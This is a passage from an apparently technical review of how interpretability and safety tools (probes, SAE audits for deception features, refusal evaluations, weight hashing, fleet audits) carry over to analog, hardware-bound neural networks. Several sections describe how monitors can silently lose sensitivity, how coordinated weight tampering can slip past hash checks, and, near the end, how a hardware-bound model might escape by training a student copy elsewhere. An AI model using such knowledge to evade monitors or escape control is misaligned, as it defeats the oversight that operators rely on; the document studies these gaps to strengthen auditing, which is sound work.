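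The most important control is the patch from B into itself. If that also fails, the researcher can't conclude anything about the difference between the chips. If it works and the patch from A fails, the researcher can try a map learned on other text, as in the model-stitching experiments. If the patch works with the map, that would mean the two networks hold the same information in different forms. If it still fails, the map may be too simple, or A may store the information elsewhere.

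Noise adds to the ambiguity. With 63 runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.35s either side of the measured difference, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. A measured difference of zero would therefore be compatible with a real effect of up to about 0.35s. To conclude that A's activation does not work in B, a researcher has to show that any remaining effect is small compared with the effect of B's own activation.

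A patch might pass this test by transferring the country correctly, yet still lose weaker features that the test doesn't measure, such as whether the text is a joke.

### Studying a digital twin

When the hardware is too noisy or too closed to study directly, researchers can analyse its digital twin, a software model of the device. They can read every number in the model and run it with the same simulated noise with and without an intervention, so that much of the noise cancels when they compare the two runs. They then have to show separately that their findings apply to the device.

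*Training of Physical Neural Networks* distinguishes two kinds of hardware. In isomorphic systems, such as memory grids, each physical operation corresponds to a step in an ordinary neural network, so a twin can consist of the effective weights plus a model of the other errors. Broken-isomorphism systems instead use whatever transformation the material naturally performs. The electrode devices in *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* are of this second kind. They turn several voltages into a current nonlinearly and have no weight matrix to recover. The electrode preferences described earlier came from twins of such devices, so they hold for the real devices only as far as the twins are accurate.

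Even a twin built from known physics leaves out some details. Luquin and colleagues calculate the "apparent weight" of each memory cell, which is lower than the programmed one because the transistors in series with the cell take up some of the voltage. IBM's simulator, described in a guide by Le Gallo and colleagues, simplifies voltage drop to save time. It treats each column separately, uses only the average current and approximates the solution with a quadratic equation.

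How well twins match real hardware depends on the measure. On the 64-core chip, an image classifier reached 92.81% accuracy, compared with 93.67% in software. A simulation that included only weight errors and 8-bit rounding nearly reproduced the hardware result. In an image-captioning test, the chip and ordinary software had almost the same average score but captioned some images differently. Average scores can hide such differences in individual answers, and those differences may be what an interpretability study is meant to explain.

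In *Physical neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control*, Vidamour, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) measured about 35,000 hardware connections one at a time. Each connection is a bank of analog filters that implements an adjustable curve. For one network trained to compute a simple formula, the hardware had a mean squared error of 1.76 × 10⁻⁴, or a typical error of about 0.013. However, they reconstructed this result from the separate measurements, so it would not include any interference between connections working at the same time. In larger networks that predicted a robot arm's position, hardware mismatch left errors about twice those of conventional software networks.

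*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) gives one reason why accurate twins are hard to make. In its analog learning circuit, changing some control voltages commonly changed the output by the same amount. If the twin has one of those voltages wrong by 5 millivolts, its output will be wrong by about 5 millivolts.

Noise calls for a different kind of twin. Manneschi, Vidamour and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Aware Training of Neuromorphic Dynamic Device Networks*, modelled magnetic devices whose response depends on earlier inputs. They drove the devices with random inputs, recorded the responses and trained two small neural networks to predict each next step. In simplified form, the model is

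xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(xₜ, uₜ)Δt + g(xₜ, uₜ, aₜ)√Δt · ξₜ

Here xₜ is the device's recent state, uₜ is the input, Δt is the time step and ξₜ is a random number. The network f predicts the average change, and g predicts the size of the noise. The extra variables aₜ help the model represent noise that is stronger at some frequencies than at others.

When Manneschi and colleagues repeated the same input on the real device, its response sometimes followed one course and sometimes another. A digital twin that included noise reproduced this spread, but one without noise predicted only a single course. Networks designed with the noise-free twin did unrealistically well in simulation and much worse on the hardware, especially with more layers, while those designed with the noisy twin kept their high accuracy on the hardware. An explanation based on the noise-free twin would probably have the same weakness,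 because it could describe a mechanism that works only without noise.

### When the outputs match but the mechanism does not

A twin can give all the right answers by different steps. In a network with two linear layers, y = W₂W₁x, the activations between the layers are h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix R, another network with first layer RW₁ and second layer W₂R⁻¹ gives

W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x

The outputs are identical for every input, but the internal activations are now Rh instead of h. Features point in different directions, and switching off the third neuron has a different effect in each network. Nonlinear layers rule out many, but not all, of these alternatives. Researchers who fit a twin only to a device's inputs and outputs therefore can't assume the twin's hidden neurons correspond to anything physical.

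Judging a physical copy of a network only by its predictions can also understate how closely it reproduces the original's internal states. *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) describes an electronic copy of a digital network of oscillators. The copy's internal oscillations closely followed the original's, but when it used the digital model's final layer, its predictions agreed only partly with the original's, because that layer relied on small differences that needed high-precision arithmetic.

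Researchers can avoid part of the problem by fitting a separate twin to each component and comparing the signals between components. Manneschi and colleagues recorded the activity of individual magnetic devices in a two-layer network and found that it correlated well with the twins' activity, despite some mismatches. A circuit that describes how these devices influence one another could then apply to the hardware, even if the neurons inside each twin have no physical counterpart.

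Whatever the twin fails to predict could also be essential to the behaviour, as with the timing mechanism that simulations of Thompson's evolved circuit never reproduced. A low average error does not rule this out. A twin that is perfect on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs and completely wrong on the last still explains about 99.99% of the variation in the output.

On a hybrid chip, researchers could test this by running the network on the hardware but replacing one tile's output with the twin's prediction. If the behaviour disappears, then returns when they restore the real output, it depends on something the twin leaves out. They would need a noisy twin, or an average over many runs, to rule out ordinary noise as the missing part.

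Researchers can also apply the same ablations and patches to the device and its digital twin. Kadu and colleagues point out that an experiment can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results for the internal states the experiment reaches. A patch may create states that normal inputs never reach, so a twin fitted to normal inputs can fail on those states. Asiaee measures agreement by averaging over a stated range of inputs and interventions. A high score when a random tenth of the components are swapped does not guarantee a high score when half are swapped, which is a much harder test.

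A simple bound in Asiaee's paper requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests to estimate a score between 0 and 1, where ε is the margin of error and 1 − δ is the confidence level. An estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 tests. Researchers should first measure how often repeated runs on the device agree. If two runs on the same chip disagree 4% of the time, a twin that disagrees with the chip about as often may already be as good as the noise allows.

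The tests should also go beyond the conditions used for fitting, to stronger inputs, longer sequences, other temperatures and activations altered by steering. This is difficult for large or dense systems. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* warns that the computing resources needed for a detailed simulation can grow exponentially with the size of the hardware. Wright and colleagues expect accurate simulation to become impractical for the densest designs, so researchers might have to fit and test a twin for each module.

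Finally, a twin becomes outdated as the device drifts. On the 64-core chip, weight errors grew over time even with rescaling. In phase-change memory, the gap between two cells that drift at different rates widens by about the same proportion with every tenfold increase in time since programming. Tests after 1, 10 and 100 hours would therefore show similar amounts of drift, whereas daily tests would show less and less new drift. Other materials and changes in temperature do not follow this schedule, so researchers would also need to retest whenever operating conditions changed.

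## Which safety tools carry over to hardware-dependent models

Some safety tools for digital models need only the model's outputs, which any chip provides, while others need its activations or weights. Those that need internal details are most at risk from a change of hardware, but even output tests can give different results on different chips.

### Behavioural evaluation

A behavioural evaluation gives a model a set of prompts and scores its answers. Büchel and colleagues ran one of the few behavioural safety tests of language models under analog noise. They used XSTest, which contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" They simulated the programming errors of the 64-core phase-change chip and repeated the test with ten sets of errors. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, and the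 ± figures show how much this varied between the sets of errors.

| Model | Harmful, no noise | Harmful, noise | Harmless, no noise | Harmless, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 82.0 | 73.3 ± 6.7 | 18.4 | 11.4 ± 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, analog version | 81.5 | 80.7 ± 2.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 77.0 | 79.1 ± 8.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, analog version | 88.5 | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 16.4 | 16.7 ± 4.3 |

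Noise reduced the original Phi-3-mini's refusals of harmful prompts by 8.7 points and of harmless ones by 7.0. The model still distinguished the two almost as well as before, but its threshold for refusing rose. In the original Llama, the threshold fell slightly. A fixed error that pushed activations along the refusal direction could produce this pattern, though nobody has checked whether that is the cause.

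The variation between chips may matter more than the average. Suppose a company requires a model to refuse at least 75% of these harmful prompts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 60% of chips running the original Phi-3-mini would fail, compared with about 1% of chips running the analog version. Ten sets of errors are too few to estimate a percentage as small as 1% well, but the difference between the two versions is large.

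Hardware-aware training also changed the models even without noise. The analog Llama refused 11.5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the original and twice as many of the harmless ones, so a safety evaluation of the original does not apply to the analog version, whatever hardware it runs on. Büchel and colleagues conclude that the analog versions tend to be more cautious, which is true of Llama, but without noise the analog Phi-3-mini refused slightly fewer prompts of both kinds than its original.

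Developers often put safety rules in a model's instructions, so its ability to follow instructions matters too. The original Llama followed every instruction in 49.5% of prompts without noise and 37.7% with it. For the analog version, the share fell only from 43.8% to 41.6%.

These simulations kept each set of errors fixed. A real chip also has dynamic noise, so a model running on it might refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If the model answers a harmful prompt 10% of the time, a user who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. Digital chatbots that choose their words at random have the same problem, but their developers can turn the randomness off.

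### Resistance to adversarial attacks

Hardware noise can also make a network harder to attack. An adversarial attack makes a small, carefully chosen change to an input so that the network gets it wrong. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier on a real phase-change chip against three attacks, one that follows the network's gradient and two that need only its outputs. They counted only images the network had classified correctly before the attack.

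Hardware-aware training made the network harder to attack in software. The network was harder still to attack on a simulated 4-bit digital accelerator, and hardest on the analog chip. However, this comparison favoured the chip, because the researchers built the attacks against it using a software model of the chip, while they built every other attack using the target system itself.

A second experiment gave the attacker full access to the chip. The researchers recorded the inputs to each layer, estimated the effective weights from the outputs, and calculated gradients from those weights. These attacks worked better than those built on the software model, but less well than attacks on the digital accelerator.

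In simulations of one noise source at a time, noise added to a tile's outputs gave more protection than noise in its weights, even when both lowered accuracy by the same amount. Protection was about the same whether the noise changed with each multiplication or was fixed when the weights were programmed. But an attacker with enough access can measure a fixed error and compensate for it, while random noise still hinders the attack however well the attacker knows the chip.

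The result suggests that analog noise makes attacks harder, but not that it is a reliable defence. Attackers can average over many runs to find a better attack, or keep trying. The protection also came with a drop in accuracy to 84.3% on the chip, about 4 points below the software version. Lammie and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as devices become more precise, and they cite simulated attacks that exploit the imperfections of resistive memory.

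An attack tailored to one analog chip may fail on others, which makes it harder to attack a whole fleet at once. Testing is also harder, because a weakness found on one chip may not appear on the next, and untested chips may have weaknesses of their own.

The evidence for language models is much weaker. Lammie and colleagues simulated RoBERTa, which was too large for their chip, on a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They found some extra robustness there too, but did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. Low precision also does not reliably protect a model. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some studies of digital quantization find that moderate rounding improves robustness, while others find that robustness rises and falls as the number of bits decreases.

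### Reading written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of trouble. This works for any model that produces text, however much it depends on its hardware. Tokens are digital, so even if noise affected the choice of a token, the model receives exactly the token in the log when it writes the next one. But engineers have to save the text when the model first writes it, because running the same prompt again may produce different reasoning.

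A model's written reasoning fails as a safety tool if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. This can happen on digital hardware too, and researchers test for it by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Analog errors could weaken the connection, for example by damaging the attention heads that carry a conclusion from the reasoning into the answer. No published study appears to have tested this on an analog chip. For a device-tolerant network, testing a sample of chips should be enough.

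Analog hardware could also lead developers to choose designs that are harder to monitor. Feng, Ye and colleagues found that a model that fills in a masked text over many rounds lost less accuracy under analog weight errors than one that writes from left to right, and that averaging out noise between rounds did not explain the difference. A masked-text model might settle on its answer before it has filled in the reasoning above it. A monitor would then need the drafts from every round to tell whether the answer or the reasoning came first.

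Models can also cope with noise by producing more text. Büchel and colleagues had their models write several solutions to each mathematics problem and used a separate scoring model to help choose an answer, which narrowed the gap between the noisy analog Llama and the original by 3.6 points. If operators widely adopted this method, monitors would have several times as much reasoning to read.

### Probes, steering vectors and SAE audits

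A probe needs access to activations in digital form. Its usual score is

s = v · h + b

where h is the activation, v is the direction that the probe has learned and b is an offset. If a chip's static deviation shifts the activations by an average of d, it shifts the average score by v · d.

Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe raises an alarm when a score exceeds 3. It catches 84% of the harmful texts and raises a false alarm on 0.13% of the harmless ones. A chip that lowers every score by 1 reduces the catch rate to 50% and almost eliminates false alarms. The operator sees fewer alarms and may well take that as good news.

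If a probe's scores shift from chip to chip, engineers can correct this by running the same reference texts on each chip and adjusting the probe's threshold. That is probably enough for device-tolerant and device-calibrated networks. A device-specific network may represent the property the probe detects along a different direction, and then engineers need to learn a map between the devices' activations or retrain the probe on that device. Probes have transferred successfully between digital models of different sizes, which suggests that a map could often work.

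Future hardware may also remove some of the places where a probe could attach. Feng, Zhou and colleagues studied designs that move attention into analog memory. On these designs, a monitor that relies on attention patterns, keys or values might be unable to read them.

Steering requires changing a model's activations, which fewer chips allow. The same steering vector may also have a weak effect on one chip and a strong effect on another, so engineers would have to calibrate its strength for each chip. The refusal results suggest that if a chip's errors mainly move the refusal threshold, a small steering vector could move it back. Nobody has tried this on analog hardware, and the corrected model would need its own safety evaluation.

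An audit with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches a model's features for signs of dangerous behaviour, such as a deception feature that activates during an ordinary task. It needs the same access as a probe but relies on thousands of features keeping their meaning. Good test scores cannot guarantee that they will, so Duan concluded that compressed models need feature-level audits.

If a previously trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds no active deception feature on an analog chip, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the feature may be too distorted for the SAE to detect. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running texts that should activate the feature and checking whether it responds. They could do this on a sample of chips for a device-tolerant network, but a device-specific network might need a new SAE, with new feature labels, for every chip.

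### Recorded weights and model identity

Some safety checks examine the weights directly, for instance to find out what fine-tuning changed. On an analog chip, these checks should cover the effective weights. In an attack on their own chip, Lammie and colleagues estimated the effective weights of a working image network well enough to improve their attacks. This is encouraging evidence because an auditor faces the same estimation problem. Drift makes the estimates out of date, so Lammie and colleagues recommend repeating them when needed. Only a device-specific network would need a separate estimate for every device.

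Weight files also help establish a model's identity. On digital hardware, a customer or regulator can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the audited model. This works because digital chips follow a fixed instruction set, which Kleiner describes as the boundary between software and hardware. On an analog chip, a matching hash shows which file someone intended to load, but the memory cells hold slightly different values from those in the file, and someone could alter them later without changing the file.

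Comparing the effective weights with the file one by one would not settle the matter. Suppose the programming errors in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix have a standard deviation of σ, and someone adds a coordinated change of only 0.1σ to each weight. No individual weight looks suspicious. But random errors largely cancel one another, so the most they can stretch any input is about

2σ√4096 = 128σ

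The coordinated change stretches one particular input pattern by

0.1σ × 4096 ≈ 410σ

A coordinated change to the weights could affect the model much more than the ordinary errors do. An auditor could find it by estimating the whole matrix of differences and calculating its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. This method would miss coordinated changes smaller than about σ/64 per weight, and it takes far more work than checking a hash.

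Some engineers deliberately tie a model to its chip. *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI* describes a chip that encrypts a model partly with keys derived from variations in its own transistors. *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data* (2025) proposes a related scheme because attackers might easily extract weights from resistive memory. Such a key could help prove which chip produced an output, but not that the chip still computes as it did when auditors tested it. It could also prevent auditors from inspecting the model unless the manufacturer gives them access.

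### How the tools compare

| Tool | Device-tolerant | Device-calibrated | Device-specific | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Test a sample of chips | Test a sample after calibration | Test every device | Simulated for tolerant language models, otherwise inferred |
| Written reasoning | Save it, and test a sample for faithfulness | The same, after calibration | Save it, and test every device | Simulated for accuracy, inferred for faithfulness |
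| Probes | Check the threshold on each chip | Check it after each calibration | Retrain or map for every device | Inferred from digital models |
| Steering vectors | Check the strength on a sample | Check it after each calibration | Find and test a vector for every device | Inferred from digital models |
| SAE audits | Recheck the features on a sample | Recheck them after calibration | Probably a new dictionary for every device | Measured for digital quantization, inferred for analog chips |
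| Weight analysis | Use the file as an approximation | Add each chip's corrections | Estimate the effective weights of every device | Estimation measured on real chips, the rest inferred |
| Identity by weight file | Confirms what someone loaded | Must also cover the corrections | Says little about the computation | Inferred |

### The cost of auditing a fleet

One audit of a digital model covers every machine that runs the same file. With analog chips, an auditor can test a random sample and estimate how many of the rest would fail. If a fraction p of all devices would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen devices all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

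n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If an auditor tests n devices and none fails, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Establishing a bound of 1% takes 299 devices, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The size of the fleet makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it. In a fleet of 1,000 devices, testing 258 is enough for the 1% bound.

One failure among 300 devices raises the bound to about 1.6%. The auditor would have to test about 475 devices in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%. If the test detects only half of the faulty devices, the auditor has to test twice as many devices for the same bound.

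A 1% upper bound on the fault rate still allows up to 100 faulty devices in a fleet of 10,000. The sample also has to be random, because chips that the manufacturer picks, or that all come from one production batch, are weak evidence about the rest of the fleet.

Rare faults are harder to rule out, because they may occur on only a few prompts or a few devices. Running more prompts on the same chips doesn't help find faults that occur only on other devices. Suppose an auditor runs 100 prompts on each of 300 chips and finds no failures in 30,000 answers. If the answers were independent, the same formula would limit the average failure rate to 1 in 10,000. But if one device in 10,000 failed on every prompt, the average failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, and the auditor would have a 97% chance of not having tested any of the faulty devices.

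Behavioural tests are practical to repeat on many chips. A test of 1,000 prompts on 300 chips produces 300,000 answers, which other software can score. Causal tests require much more work. With 63 runs in each of two arms, testing the effect of a single component on 300 chips takes 37,800 runs, and a network has many components. An auditor would probably run detailed causal tests on a few chips and use less demanding tests on the others.

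Testing a sample of device-specific networks shows only how reliable the training process is. Each device in effect has its own model, so good results on 300 devices do not guarantee that any particular untested device would also do well. An operator who needs assurance about every device has to test them all.

### When an audit expires

An audit describes a chip on the day of the test, and drift gradually makes that description less accurate. On a phase-change chip, rescaling the outputs corrects the average loss of conductance but not the growing gap between cells that drift at different rates. If two cells have drift coefficients that differ by Δν, and the audit took place at time t₀ after programming, the gap that has opened since the audit is approximately

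Δν · ln(t/t₀)

If the network can tolerate an additional gap of ε, the audit expires at

t = t₀ · exp(ε/Δν)

With Δν = 0.01 and a tolerance of 3%, the exponential is about 20. An audit one day after programming would expire on day 20, and a second audit on day 20 would last until about day 400. Drift is fastest at the start, so auditing a chip immediately after programming is wasteful. Auditors would have to find the tolerance by experiment, and a subtle safety behaviour may tolerate less drift than average accuracy does.

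A fixed schedule is not enough, because temperature can alter a chip within minutes. Several events should therefore trigger a new test:

- Someone rewrites the memory cells. Even with the same file, this creates new programming errors and restarts the fast phase of drift.
- Someone recalibrates the chip or changes its adapters.
- The temperature or supply voltage leaves the range that the audit covered.
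- The chip's responses to a fixed set of reference inputs move outside their usual range.

Recalibration corrects the drift that would invalidate an audit, but it also produces a network that nobody has audited. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short test after each calibration and a full audit whenever the corrections are unusually large.

The reference inputs can run automatically every day, but at the usual 5% alarm level, a fleet of 10,000 healthy chips would produce about 500 false alarms a day. A limit of four standard deviations would produce fewer than one a day. The check could still miss a change in a behaviour that the reference inputs don't test, so they should include prompts that the model ought to refuse.

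### Would hardware-bound AI be safer?

The extra work might be worthwhile if models tied to their hardware were less dangerous. The main argument that they would be comes from Hinton's comparison of digital and analog intelligence. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls immortality and the pooling of weights two huge advantages of digital AI over people, and estimates that pooling makes digital AI millions of times more efficient at sharing information. A model bound to one chip would have neither advantage, so it should learn more slowly and be easier to shut down.

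In his abstracts, Hinton warns about digital AI, and the claim that analog AI would be safer is an inference from those warnings. He also mentions an advantage of immortality, that it should make digital minds less prone to religion and war. But he thinks people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

Analog copies can pool their learning in some cases. In the earlier single-weight example, training on device A sets the weight to w\* − δ_A, where w\* is the ideal value and δ_A is the device's deviation. Averaging the full weights of n such devices would replace each device's own correction with the average one. The expected loss would rise from 0 to σ²(1 − 1/n), which for large n is almost as high as with no tuning. But if new data moves the ideal value by Δ, each device can estimate Δ and add the average of all the estimates to its own weight.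 Each device then keeps its own correction and still benefits from the others' data.

This works only if a weight has the same role on every device. That would probably be true of networks that started from the same model and changed only slightly, but not of networks that developed different internal structures on different chips. Engineers are also working on analog hardware for pooled training. A news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes a memristor chip designed for federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and share the results.

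Networks can exchange knowledge through distillation even if they have nothing in common internally. Hinton calls this slow and painful, which is true for people, but for machines the speed depends on how much text the transfer takes. Büchel and colleagues used 20 billion tokens to train their analog models, although these started from the original weights, which made training much easier. A single chip writing 1,000 tokens a second would need about 231 days to produce that much text. But any number of students could learn from the same text, and if one student were digital, anyone could then copy it.

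Someone could also extract the weights directly, as Lammie and colleagues partly did by estimating them from outside. Owners would have a strong reason to do so, because without a backup they could lose an expensive model when a chip breaks. Each backup makes the model less mortal and weakens the safety argument.

Dependence on hardware would delay a model's escape more than prevent it. The model could not simply send a file to another computer. It would have to train a student model there to match its outputs, and if this took long, it could give operators valuable time to notice. But developers also could not fix a fault in every device by sending out one new file, and they would have to audit each student separately, because matching outputs does not copy the mechanism that the auditors studied.

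Developers may also not choose hardware-bound AI, since it is slower. According to Noema, Hinton argued in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford that digital computation is better at acquiring knowledge than the analog computation in brains, and will one day prevail. If so, hardware-bound AI would reduce the danger only where it replaced digital systems rather than operating alongside them. Most large analog models now under study are designed to run on many chips, so they would lack the supposed protection anyway.

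Rager and Webster argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware could make AI harder to understand and audit. They focused on nanowire networks, which assemble themselves into a different tangle on every device. They knew of no active research on interpretability at the hardware level, and found only one paragraph on misaligned AI in a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing. They proposed funding researchers who already build such hardware to work on its safety.

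Rager and Webster's claim that nobody was doing this work is now only partly true. Stern and colleagues' analysis of resistor networks and Pandey and colleagues' maps of a transistor circuit are steps towards explaining physical networks, though both study systems far smaller than a language model. Rager and Webster's concern about interpretability has held up better, since nearly every tool in the table needs extra work on device-specific hardware. The urgency is more doubtful, because they themselves say that nanowire networks mostly have short-term memory and that engineers cannot yet control how they change, which limits what anyone can build with them.

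Rager and Webster also worry that hobbyists could eventually make self-assembled hardware from kits, because it might not need the clean rooms and precise equipment of a chip factory. A model bound to its device is hard to copy, which could make it easier to control, but if the devices were cheap and easy to make, governments would find it harder to know how many people were training their own models.
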